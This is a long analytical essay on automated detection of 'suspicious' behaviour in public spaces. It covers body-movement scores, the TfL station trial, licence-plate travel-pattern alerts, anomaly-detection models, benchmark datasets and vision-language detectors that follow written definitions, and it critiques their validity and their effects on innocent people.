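In *Rating Whole-Body Suspiciousness Factors in Automated Surveillance of a Public Area*, Rowe and Chan (2011) tried to measure suspicion in general. They argued that suspicious behavior shows signs of deception as well as being unusual, and they looked for these signs in whole-body movement. Their software turned seven clues into numbers $c_1, \dots, c_7$ between 0 and 1 and calculated a weighted average, $S = \sum_i w_i c_i$. The table lists their clues and weights, and the last column applies them to the station.

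| Clue | Weight | Who would probably score high |
|---|---|---|
| Being in a rarely visited spot | 0.04 | Rough sleeper |
| Unusual speed | 0.24 | Rough sleeper, traveler, anyone running for a train |
| Unusual speed or direction for that spot | 0.08 | Tourist doubling back |
| Acceleration, including changes of direction | 0.24 | Tourist, vendor |
| Looking smaller than before, as if partly hidden | 0.16 | Anyone behind a pillar |
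| A short path | 0.04 | Anyone the tracker soon loses |
| Closeness to other suspicious people | 0.20 | The vendor's customers |

The pickpocket moves like the crowd and would score low on most of these clues. Who else stands out depends on the settings. Rowe and Chan measured acceleration over intervals from 0.2 to 3.2 seconds, because short intervals pick up sudden grabs and long ones pick up slow wandering. An operator who kept only the short intervals would be looking for thieves, while one who kept only the long intervals would mostly find people like the tourist. Giving closeness more weight raises the suspicion scores of the vendor's customers, even if they behave the same way.

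Rowe and Chan tested the score on 71,236 images in 106 sequences. These show 53 parking-lot scenes, each filmed in both infrared and color in the winter of 2004–05. Most scenes included staged suspicious behavior, such as leaving or removing objects, loitering by people or cars, running, and appearing in unusual places. In one scene, a car pulled up to the curb and a van stopped beside it for a while.

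They reported success rates of 66 percent on infrared video and 64 percent on color video. Both are F-scores, calculated as $F = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision, the share of flagged behavior that was suspicious, and $R$ is the share of suspicious behavior that was flagged. On color video, $P$ was 60 percent and $R$ was 69 percent. The infrared score is less reliable because its overall precision of 61 percent is lower than the precision in each of the three categories it combines, which is mathematically impossible.

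Even the color result depends on how much suspicious behavior the experimenters staged. Suspicious behavior made up about 10 percent of the activity, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 5 percent. If it made up only 0.1 percent, little more than 1 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Acceleration alone accounted for more than 90 percent of the score's performance. Rowe and Chan took acceleration as a sign that a person is making decisions, which seems reasonable, but passengers in a station make decisions all the time. In an earlier experiment by Rowe, ordinary walking scored an average of 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Five kinds of staged suspicious behavior scored between 1.06 and 1.19, so the highest was one standard deviation above ordinary walking.

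Many of the errors in this work came from software that separated a windshield from its car or lost track of people behind obstacles. Neural networks have since replaced those methods. Designers today would usually train a network on the video itself or describe the behavior to a vision-language model, so the old accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. However, Rowe and Chan published a list of clues and weights that anyone can dispute, which a neural network does not provide.

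### The alerts at Willesden Green

The trial at Willesden Green tested many proxies in a working station. TfL staff and specialists began with 77 possible uses and chose 11, including detecting people on the tracks, wheelchairs and litter. The table shows the proxies closest to suspicious behavior, with counts that include staged tests.

| What TfL wanted to find | What the software detected | Alerts | Documented problem |
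|---|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | People passing a gate together, jumping over it, crawling under it or pushing it open | Over 26,000 | Parents with children |
| Trespassing | People passing closed-off gates | About 7,000 | Train drivers doing their jobs |
| People at risk on the platform | More than 30 seconds over the yellow line | 2,194 | – |
| People at risk on the platform | More than 10 minutes on a bench | 1,953 | Shadows in strong sunlight |
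| People at risk in the ticket hall | More than 15 minutes in the hall | 20 | – |
| Bikes and e-scooters | The shape of a bike or scooter | 644 | Children's scooters |
| Aggression | Raised arms | 66 | No reported workplace violence |

The bench rule produced almost a hundred times as many alerts as the ticket-hall rule. The zone probably matters more than the five-minute difference in their time limits, because people sit on benches to wait. The alert count doesn't measure how many of the people on benches were in distress.

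Alert counts also depend on how the software has been trained. TfL's team watched hours of recordings to find fare evasion that the software had missed, then retrained it on those cases. Alerts then rose sharply. A manager who saw only the monthly totals could easily have concluded that more passengers were evading fares.

The team's records make errors harder to interpret as well. When the software correctly detected a parent and child passing a gate together, the team marked the alert "Invalid", the category for wrong detections. An auditor who counted invalid alerts would therefore mix detection errors with errors in defining what to detect. The litter alerts are an example of the second kind of error. The software was very accurate at finding newspapers and paper cups, but staff found the alerts so annoying that TfL switched them off.

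TfL also changed how it used the measurements. It first blurred every face, but when it extended the trial by six months, it unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders to look for repeat offenders. Staff submitted too few reports to build a case against anyone.

### From bodies to journeys

License-plate readers let police apply similar measurements to journeys. A reader records a plate, a place and a time. A series of these records forms a path whose points may be hours apart. The zone can be a border region, and the dwell time is the length of a visit.

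*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that the U.S. Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers nationwide. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents have treated short trips to the border region, rental cars and travel on back roads as suspicious, and have looked for drivers who seem to avoid checkpoints. The reporters could not determine how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround.

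In 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, went to a business meeting with a colleague and drove back. A sheriff's deputy pulled him over at the Border Patrol's request. The deputy accused him of drifting out of his lane, but dashcam footage later contradicted this, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). Deputies held Schott for more than an hour, searched his truck and found nothing.

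Agents and local police call this a "whisper stop". Federal agents send a tip, and a local officer finds a traffic violation to hide the real reason for the stop. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that Texas traffic law offers "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". This undermines the requirement for specific facts in *Terry v. Ohio*, because the officer can cite a fact about the driving, and a judge may never learn about the travel pattern or ask whether it justified suspicion. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about its hidden plate readers.

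A flag can also influence how officers interpret what they find. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone, after the Border Patrol had suggested that his truck might contain contraband. He was delivering packages from immigrant families in South Carolina. Officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash and the truck. His employer estimates the case cost $20,000 in legal fees.

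The Border Patrol's parent agency, U.S. Customs and Border Protection, defends the program as a way to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It told the Associated Press that a strict policy framework, federal law and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers, but it would not describe specific operations, citing national security. American courts have generally allowed police to record license plates on public roads.

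The evidence that the program works is thin and contradictory. One former agent claimed that 85 percent of searches found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another part of the agency knew of no successes based on travel patterns alone. After the search of Schott's truck found nothing, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". None of the three gave a count of flags and outcomes, which the agency would need to calculate a hit rate.

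Plate records are also incomplete. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2026) describes a police stop in September 2025, when Grace Knowles was driving from New Orleans to Florida. As she remembers it, the officer said that he worked with the FBI and that her plate showed "suspicious travel patterns". He doubted that she had been in New Orleans, because his system had no record of her there, until she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. A driver can be missing from the records because she was never in the city or because she didn't pass a working camera, and the officer had assumed the first.

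More cameras would fill some of these gaps but also expose more drivers to the algorithm. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) describes new plate readers in Southern California that appear to belong to the Border Patrol.

### Alerts for vehicles seen in several states

Flock Safety (2025) sells police a simpler measure of journeys. In a February 2025 press release, the company announced alerts for "suspect vehicles" that its cameras had detected in more than one state within 30 days. It reasons that drug traffickers, human traffickers and organized shoplifters often cross state lines.

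Many other people do too. Someone who lives in Kansas City, Missouri, and works in Kansas City, Kansas, is in two states every working day, while a smuggler can drive hundreds of miles across Texas without leaving the state. The choice of boundary determines who stands out, as with the zone in the ticket hall.

Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objects that Flock has moved from helping police investigate suspects to generating suspicion. He points out that the public knows nothing about the algorithm's logic, training data or error rates, and he doubts that any travel pattern can identify criminals without including far more innocent people. Whether Flock has made this shift depends on what it means by "suspect vehicles", which its wording leaves unclear. An alert that a car has crossed a state line is ordinary investigative information if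 police are already looking for the car, but Stanley is right about the shift if the crossing is what makes the car suspect.

Flock has since announced several changes in response to criticism, including case codes for every search and more local control over what other departments may search for. The ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reviews these changes, and none of them addresses the objection to movement alerts. However, Flock is also reducing the standard storage period from one month to one week. This could limit the alerts, because software can't compare sightings from the past 30 days if it deletes them after seven. Police departments can still choose to keep the data longer.

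### Testing whether dwell time measures suspicion

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapt these methods to software. They call what is being measured a construct and ask whether a measurement of it is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results under similar conditions, and valid, meaning that it captures the construct. Researchers still use the framework. For example, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' work, as its section on measurement theory explains.

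Dwell time can be an unreliable measure, regardless of what it indicates about behavior. If the traveler waits for 25 minutes on two evenings and the tracker loses her behind a pillar on one of them, the system may flag her only on the other. The operator can test reliability cheaply by having staff repeat the same wait at different times and in different parts of the hall.

The easiest test of validity is whether the results look plausible. Dwell time is a reasonably plausible measure, since some thieves wait for a victim and most passengers don't stay in a ticket hall for long. Jacobs and Wallach treat plausibility as necessary but weak evidence, because it depends on who is judging.

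A measurement should also cover the whole construct. For loitering, dwell time covers the stay but not the apparent lack of purpose. It is an even worse measure of suspicion, because it leaves out everything the pickpocket does. When people disagree about a construct, Jacobs and Wallach ask designers to specify which understanding they are measuring. The operator would have to write "people who may be planning a theft" or "people who may need help", and the second might fit a long stay on a bench much better.

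Next, the operator can compare dwell time with other measurements of the same construct, such as guards' independent judgments. Agreement is encouraging only if the other measurement is sound. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that predicts reoffending from arrest records. Its scores would probably agree with those of other software based on arrests, but both would miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Similarly, guards who suspect anyone standing around would agree with a dwell-time alarm because they make the same mistake.

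Dwell time should not vary with factors unrelated to suspicion. If every train is 20 minutes late, the alarm will flag many more people, although nobody in the hall has become more likely to steal. It may also flag more people from groups that have to wait longer, such as passengers who need assistance to board.

To find out whether dwell time predicts anything, the operator needs outcomes that the rule does not already include, such as confirmed thefts. TfL made a good start by using past suicide attempts to set some time limits. Records of those attempts can show how long people in crisis stayed on a platform, but not what share of the people who stay that long are in crisis. That share is probably very small at a station with nearly 2,000 bench alerts in a year. The operator can also test whether the measurement supports a reasonable hypothesis. For instance, if long stays are a sign of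 planned theft, alerts should be more common in the parts of the station where thefts happen.

Finally, Jacobs and Wallach ask what happens when people use the measurement. For dwell time, that depends largely on who receives the alert. A false alarm about a woman on a bench leads to a short conversation if a member of staff asks her whether she is all right, but it could lead to a search if the alert goes to the police.

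## Learning what is normal from recorded data

A dwell-time alarm depends on a limit that somebody picked. The station operator could instead record the station for a few weeks, use software to learn what usually happens there, and flag whatever differs from it. Statisticians worked on outlier detection long before anyone applied it to surveillance video. In 1980, Douglas Hawkins defined an outlier as an observation that lies so far from the rest "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism".

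Hawkins was writing about data. A chemist who gets one reading far from the other nineteen may suspect a faulty instrument and discard that reading. When the observations are of people in a ticket hall, the suspicion falls on the person who differs from the others.

### Rare, different and worth a response

The definition combines two claims, that an observation is rare and that something other than the usual process produced it, but the first can be true without the second. *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) quotes an earlier definition by Grubbs (1969), which allows that an outlier may be only an extreme case of ordinary random variation. Hawkins accepted this too. According to *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023), he distinguished extreme values that the usual process occasionally produces from values that a second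 process has mixed into the data.

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the people in the ticket hall are there for something other than travel. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a traveler behaves in a way $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that one of the others does. Then

$$P(\text{not traveling} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p(x) + \pi\, q(x)}$$

If 1 percent of people are not traveling, and 2 percent of travelers and 5 percent of the others stay for 25 minutes or more, then the probability that someone who stays that long is not traveling is about 2.5 percent. The waiting traveler's long stay is rare, but she is still almost certainly waiting for a train. This calculation requires $q$, and estimating it would take many recordings of people who came for other reasons. Most detectors leave $q$ out and treat a low $p$ as enough to flag someone.

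Surveillance also depends on a third claim, that the person deserves a response, and neither $p$ nor $q$ contains information about that. The five people in the station show how one of these claims can be true without another.

| | Rare on the recordings | There for something other than travel | Deserves a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting traveler | Yes | No | No |
| Rough sleeper | No, he is there every night | Yes | Perhaps an offer of help |
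| Street vendor | Yes | Yes | The station manager thinks so |
| Lost tourist | Yes | No | Directions, or a welfare check |
| Pickpocket | No | Yes | Yes |

A detector of rare behavior flags the traveler, the vendor and the tourist. It misses the only thief.

### Scoring by low probability

In the most direct method, the software estimates $p$ from ordinary recordings and gives each observation the score

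$$s(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

so that less probable behavior gets a higher score. Suppose the recordings show that one person in 50 stays in the hall for at least 25 minutes at five in the afternoon, but only one in 2,000 does so at three in the morning. The traveler scores 3.9 in the afternoon and 7.6 at night. With a threshold of 6, the software would leave her alone by day and flag her at night, much as a guard would.

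The software can do this only because the designer told it to take the hour into account. If she had also included train delays, it might have found that half the people waiting for a late train stay that long, and the traveler's score would have dropped to 0.7. The designer still decides which circumstances can excuse a long wait, even though she no longer sets the limit in minutes.

Another difficulty is that nobody has removed the unusual people from the recordings. Olteanu and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the right model of normal data would make it easy to find the outliers, and knowing the outliers would make it easy to build the model.

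For example, nine people might stay in the hall for 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 minutes, an average of 4 minutes with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The traveler's 25-minute wait would then be 18 standard deviations above average. If the data also include the rough sleeper, who stays for eight hours, the average rises to 52 minutes and the standard deviation to 143. The traveler's wait is then about 0.2 standard deviations below average, and the rough sleeper's stay is only three above it.

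Statisticians have robust methods for limiting the influence of outliers. The median, for example, is 4 minutes with or without the rough sleeper. These methods base what is normal on the majority of the data, which is sensible when the outliers are faulty readings but more debatable when they are people.

### Scoring by reconstruction or prediction error

Video has far too many pixels for anyone to tabulate probabilities directly, so designers often use a neural network's errors instead. An autoencoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the frame from the list. After training on ordinary footage, it should rebuild commuters well and unfamiliar scenes badly. The score is the difference between the frame $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

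$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

A predictive model uses the same formula, except that $\hat{x}$ is the frame predicted from the preceding frames. The 2025 survey by Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues lists both methods among the main current approaches that train only on normal video. Another of these approaches shuffles pieces of a clip and trains a network to restore their order, on the assumption that the network will fail on unfamiliar behavior.

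All of these scores depend on what the software measures. Ramachandra and Jones (2019), in *Street Scene*, divided the view of a street into small overlapping squares and stored examples of normal activity for each square. They scored each new clip by its distance from the nearest stored example. Busy parts of the road needed between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, while a blank wall needed one. The method worked fairly well for jaywalkers and illegal U-turns, which involve distinctive movement.

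The software had trouble detecting loitering. One version measured only motion, so it could not detect people standing still at all. A second version compared each frame with a continually updated picture of the empty street. It could detect the moment when someone stopped walking, but within a few frames it had absorbed the motionless person into the background. In the station, it would soon stop detecting the rough sleeper for the same reason.

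### Ranking videos with and without an anomaly

In *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) argued against learning only from normal footage. Nobody can record every kind of normal behavior, so software trained this way will, they argued, flag harmless things that were missing from its training footage. They trained on examples of harm as well. To save labor, their annotators marked only whether a training video contained an anomaly, not when it happened.

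The software cuts each video into 32 segments and gives every segment a score between 0 and 1. It then takes the highest-scoring segment $a_i$ of a video with an anomaly and the highest-scoring segment $n_i$ of a normal video, and calculates a loss that training tries to reduce:

$$\ell = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \max_i f(a_i) + \max_i f(n_i)\bigr)$$

If the top scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is $1 - 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7$. Training pushes the first score up and the second down until they are as far apart as possible. Two smaller terms discourage scores that jump between neighboring segments and scores that stay high throughout a video, since most crimes are short:

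$$\lambda_1 \sum_i \bigl(f(a_i) - f(a_{i+1})\bigr)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i f(a_i)$$

The loss does not identify which segment contains the crime. The software may raise the score of the right segment, or of another that looks unlike the normal videos, for example because of its background scenery.

Sultani and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 percent is chance. Their method reached 75.4 percent. An autoencoder trained only on normal video reached 50.6 percent, and its false alarm rate on normal footage was 27.2 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for Sultani's method. An older technique, which rebuilds video from a stock of learned patterns, reached 65.5 percent. It tended to miss crimes because it rebuilt them almost as well as everything else.

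The new method still raised a false alarm when people gathered in a street to watch a relay race, and it missed a burglar climbing through an office window in the dark. Researchers have since refined it, for instance by using one model's scores as provisional labels for training the next. The approach remains standard for training on loosely labeled video and gives whoever chooses the labels a lot of influence.

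### What the standard datasets call abnormal

Researchers compare detectors on a handful of public datasets. The table combines descriptions from Ramachandra and Jones, Sultani and colleagues, and SVIP Lab's web page *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)*.

| Dataset | Place | Examples of abnormal events |
|---|---|---|
| UCSD Pedestrian | Campus walkways | Cyclists, skaters, small carts, wheelchairs, people walking across the path |
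| Subway | Station entrance and exit | Jumping the turnstile, walking the wrong way, loitering, cleaning the walls |
| CUHK Avenue | Path beside a building | Throwing papers or a bag, running, loitering, a child skipping |
| Street Scene | Two-lane street | Jaywalking, cycling outside the lane, loitering, walking a dog |
| UCF-Crime | Many places, from online videos | Robbery, assault, arson, shoplifting, arrest |

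Li, Mahadevan and Vasconcelos released the UCSD videos, the most widely used of these. The normal videos show people on foot, so a person in a wheelchair counts as abnormal, just as a cart does. This is a reasonable way to test whether software notices something new, but it is an alarming basis for a security product, particularly for people in small minorities. Counts of the abnormal events also differ. Ramachandra and Jones count 54 in one part of the dataset and 23 in the other, while SVIP Lab counts 40 and 12 and describes all of them as vehicles. Part of the difference may come from how they divided the footage into events.

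For Street Scene, Ramachandra and Jones listed what they would accept as normal. Pedestrians had to be walking, jogging or pushing a stroller in one direction on the sidewalk, getting in or out of a car, or standing at a parking meter. They then selected about an hour of training video that met these conditions. They counted any other activity as an anomaly, including 36 cases of loitering, eight of a worker in the bushes, six of a pedestrian turning around, two of a person sitting on a bench and one of a parking officer writing a ticket.

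Jaywalking was the most common anomaly, with 61 cases in about 2.7 hours of test video, or one every 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Ramachandra and Jones chose which sequences to include, so this may not be the true rate on that street, but jaywalking was common in the footage. It was missing from the training video because the researchers had excluded it, so a detector that flags it has learned their rules about the street. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that the dataset's anomalies range from illegal acts to events that simply do not occur in the training video, such as someone walking a pet. A detector's score does not show whether an event it flags is illegal or only missing from the training video.

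*A Day on Campus* (2020) relies on frequency by design and gives a person distributing information as an example of an infrequent event. Handing out leaflets is unusual, but it is also protected in most democracies.

The UCF-Crime dataset covers 13 kinds of event that Sultani and colleagues chose for their impact on public safety: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, road accidents, burglary, explosions, fighting, robbery, shooting, stealing, shoplifting and vandalism. These are much closer to what police want to find, though arrests are made by the police themselves. Ten annotators searched the video sites YouTube and LiveLeak for each kind of event and discarded videos in which the anomaly was unclear. This made the labels cleaner but removed the cases on which a station's staff would disagree. Half of the 1,900 videos contain an anomaly, a far higher share than any station would record.

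Researchers still use these categories. In *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Etemadi Naeen, Mohammadzade and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) trained a model to tell normal video from burglary, fighting, arson and explosions with 92.4 percent accuracy. They also list "subjective definition" among the field's main problems. Their categories avoid most of that problem, since few observers would disagree about whether a video shows an explosion.

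### Asking annotators about facts or about rules

An operator who wants labels for her own station could try to keep judgment out of them by asking annotators only for facts, such as whether a person is lying down or approaching strangers, and letting the software apply the station's rules. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether someone has broken a rule. The team included Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier compared AI objectives to incomplete contracts.

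The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, rules about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people label each one under each of two conditions. In the first condition, people did not know about the code and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers recorded a violation if a person saw any of the three. In the second, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

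The two procedures should be logically equivalent, but people found more violations when asked only about facts. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, answers differed significantly between the two conditions on 38 percent of the images, and on 63 percent of the images that people found hard to agree on.

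A significant gap remained in a third condition, in which Balagopalan and colleagues told people the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, so missing context does not explain the gap. They suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt once an answer amounts to an accusation, since a mistaken finding of guilt can hurt someone.

The models reproduced the difference, and in all four settings those trained on the factual labels wrongly reported violations more often than those trained on people's direct judgments, which served as the standard for both. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. For the online comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for switching to a larger model.

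In the station, 11 of 20 annotators might say the vendor is "hanging around", while only eight say he is breaking the rule against loitering. That 15-point gap is within the range of the experiment. A majority vote would then label him a violator only if the annotators were asked whether he is hanging around.

The experiment is limited as evidence about suspicion. All the participants came from one online labor platform, and the researchers deliberately avoided features that depend on a person's intentions. For loitering, the gap may be a different size or even run in the opposite direction. For example, annotators who have just read about a wave of thefts might become harsher when asked for a judgment. Before paying for a hundred thousand labels, an operator should test this by putting the two questions to different annotators about the same hundred clips.

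Direct judgments also include the annotators' prejudices, which a question about posture would at least partly keep out. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting judgments under conditions designed to limit bias, but acknowledge that this is expensive.

### Equal test scores and different behavior

Even after the operator has settled the labels, training leaves some behavior to chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports on 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and other arbitrary details. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy was about 76 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 20 percent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary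 test did little to predict its rank on the damaged images.

Two of the models also gave different answers for about a quarter of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and for half of the photographs showing the same kinds of object in unfamiliar settings. Larger models that had first trained on far more images differed less often, on 9 percent of the ordinary photographs and 25 percent of the others. These results date from 2020 and today's models are larger, so the exact figures are out of date, but the comparison suggests that scale reduces the problem without removing it.

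In another experiment, the team trained ten models to detect eye disease. Their results varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Similarly, a suspicious behavior detector that passed every test on an operator's old cameras could perform unpredictably on new ones.

Suppose someone wants to detect people who collapse. The test set has 95 clips of commuters and five in which an actor falls to the floor. Detector A has learned to flag anyone lying down, and Detector B a sudden drop in a person's height.

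| | Lying down | Largest drop in one second | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 commuters | No | Under 0.2 m | – | – |
| 5 staged collapses | Yes | Over 1 m | flag | flag |
| Rough sleeper | Yes | Under 0.2 m | flag | – |

Both detectors get all 100 test clips right. In use, A flags the rough sleeper every night and B never does. But B would also miss a passenger who feels faint, lowers herself slowly to the floor and loses consciousness, so it is not better in every case.

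Clips of people asleep on cardboard would distinguish A from B, but someone would have to label them first. If annotators answer "Is this person lying on the floor?", their labels will support A. If they answer "Does this person need a member of staff?", many of the labels may support B, and some annotators will disagree. The operator can reduce the role of chance by training several models with different seeds and reviewing the people they classify differently, because her instructions and data don't settle those cases.

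### Keeping the model of normal up to date

What is normal in a station changes. A new timetable moves the rush hour, and a closed entrance sends everyone past a different camera. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues note that a model that does not adapt raises false alarms about the new routine, while one that adapts too readily begins to accept real anomalies. If the operator's software retrains every night, it will probably treat the rough sleeper as normal within a couple of weeks, along with a group of men who harass passengers every evening. The software learns what people in the station usually do, which may include behavior that passengers have good reasons to object to.

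Designers can now use vision-language models to represent normal behavior as written rules. *Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to describe what people and vehicles do in ordinary footage from a camera, and a second to condense these descriptions into rules for that scene. A small, fast model then compares new video with the rules and passes anything doubtful to a larger one. When 1 percent of frames were anomalous, the system ran about 150 times faster than the large model alone, but its AUROC was 2.8 percent lower. Staff can read the rules and add prohibitions, which they cannot do with an autoencoder.

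Zheng and colleagues prefer rules about normal behavior to a list of dangers. To test the list approach, they had a language model list possible anomalies and searched for those. This found only 27 percent of the anomalies in one campus dataset and 22 percent in another. The result shows that lists are incomplete, but it depends on what the datasets label as anomalous. Zheng and colleagues give skateboarding on a pedestrian lane as an example of what a list would miss, but an operator who cares only about violence might not want it flagged.

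Their system also discards frames without movement before analysis, and this lost almost no anomalies in either dataset. But at three in the morning, when the rough sleeper is alone in the hall, this step could exclude him from the analysis entirely, and it could also exclude someone who is motionless after a stroke.

Home cameras apply the idea to a single household. In January 2026, Ring, Amazon's video doorbell company, announced Unusual Event Alerts, which treat the household's routine as "normal." A single home gives software very little data to learn from. If the software learned from one month of recordings, a visitor who comes at random about once a month would have a 37 percent chance ($e^{-1}$) of not appearing in them. The software could then treat a grandmother on an unplanned visit as a stranger. It would also treat a thief dressed as a courier as normal, because deliveries are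 part of the routine.

A homeowner is still better placed than the station operator to handle such alerts. She gets only a few, recognizes her own relatives, and can decide what deserves a response. But her household's routine determines what counts as unusual, and the people walking past her door have no say in that. If she forwards a clip to the police or her neighbors, the passersby in it will have to explain themselves to someone who has never seen the routine.

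## Describing suspicion in words to a vision-language model

Software that learns a routine flags departures from it, including harmless ones. The station operator could instead describe what she wants reported and have a vision-language model look for it. She might type "a person taking something out of a stranger's bag" in the morning and "a person lying on the floor" in the afternoon. Researchers call this open-world video anomaly detection.

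Describing suspicion in words could resolve the underspecification, but only if the model's flags change when the description changes. The operator could then settle each of the five open cases in the station with a sentence, such as "Ignore people who are waiting for a train." The theft officer, the station manager and the suicide-prevention worker would no longer have to agree, because each could run a separate definition on the same cameras. Passengers could read the definitions and object to them.

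### From a sentence to a score

Some detectors use CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The detector scores each frame by how closely its list matches the list for the operator's description. Other detectors ask a generative model whether the described event is happening and use its written answer as the score.

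A model's written answer leaves out the probability behind it. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.56 for one clip and 0.94 for another, it answers "Yes" to both, and software that receives only the answers cannot rank the clips by urgency. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) measured this loss with four open models on the UCF-Crime videos. The average AUROC was 72.2 percent using only the yes-or-no answers and 85.3 percent using the probability of "Yes" from the same models, images and prompt.

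Asking for a finer rating helps less than one might expect. On a scale with 91 possible ratings, the models used only about 13. A buyer comparing two products may therefore conclude that one has a better model when the difference comes from how the vendors convert answers into scores.

### Definition following and definition blindness

In a second paper, Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, ask whether detectors use the supplied definition at all. Definition following means that what a detector flags changes to match the definition. The failure to do this is definition blindness. In the clearest case, the score of frame $t$ in video $V$ is the same for every definition $z$:

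$$S_t(V, z) = a_t(V)$$

Such a detector can still be good at finding trouble. If a video contains a shooting and then an explosion, the detector gives both a high score, whichever one the user asked for.

Researchers already had a test, Drift@5, that varies the definition. It comes from the developers of LaGoVAD, a detector that takes a written definition as input. The tester picks five sets of event types from a dataset. For each set, the detector should score frames of those events above all other frames. The other frames include anomalies that the definition excludes, but most are ordinary footage.

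AUROC compares pairs of frames, counting ties as half. The pairs can be sorted by whether the other frame is normal or an excluded anomaly, which gives a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \omega\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{normal}} + (1-\omega)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{excluded}}$$

Here $\omega$ is the number of normal frames divided by the number of normal and excluded frames together. On UCF-Crime, $\omega$ is 96.4 percent. LaGoVAD scored 80.8 percent against normal frames and 49.9 percent against excluded anomalies, so its total was

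$$0.964 \times 80.8 + 0.036 \times 49.9 \approx 79.7$$

The 49.9 percent is no better than chance. LaGoVAD could distinguish a robbery from ordinary activity, but not from the crimes it had been instructed to exclude. The total barely reflects this failure, since it would have been 81.5 percent if every comparison with the excluded anomalies had been correct and 77.9 percent if every one had been wrong.

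Song and Lee then tested a part of LaGoVAD that processes the video before the definition enters the model, so its scores cannot depend on the definition. On XD-Violence, a dataset of violent events, this part scored 84.7 percent on Drift@5, compared with 85.9 percent for the full model. On MSAD, which covers many kinds of scene, the scores were 84.7 and 85.2 percent. An operator would therefore have gained at most 1.2 points from the full model's editable definitions.

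### Testing whether the text matters

The paper proposes three better tests. The first removes the normal frames and checks whether the detector ranks the requested event above other anomalies. The second keeps the footage the same and changes only the definition, so any gain must come from the matching text. The third repeats the second on videos with more than one event, first using clips that the researchers joined together and then using 43 XD-Violence videos that already contained several events.

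The first three result columns below are for UCF-Crime. VadCLIP is an older detector based on CLIP, the next four models are general vision-language models, and DeCoS is the fix that Song and Lee propose.

| Detector | Requested event ranked above other anomalies (50 is chance) | Gain from the matching definition | Gain in joined clips | Gain in natural videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 45.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
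| VadCLIP | 52.0 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 56.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 64.9 | 14.5 | 26.7 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 62.5 | 13.2 | 21.8 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3 | 11.7 | 20.0 | −6.1 |
| DeCoS | 76.1 | 30.0 | 39.1 | 36.1 |

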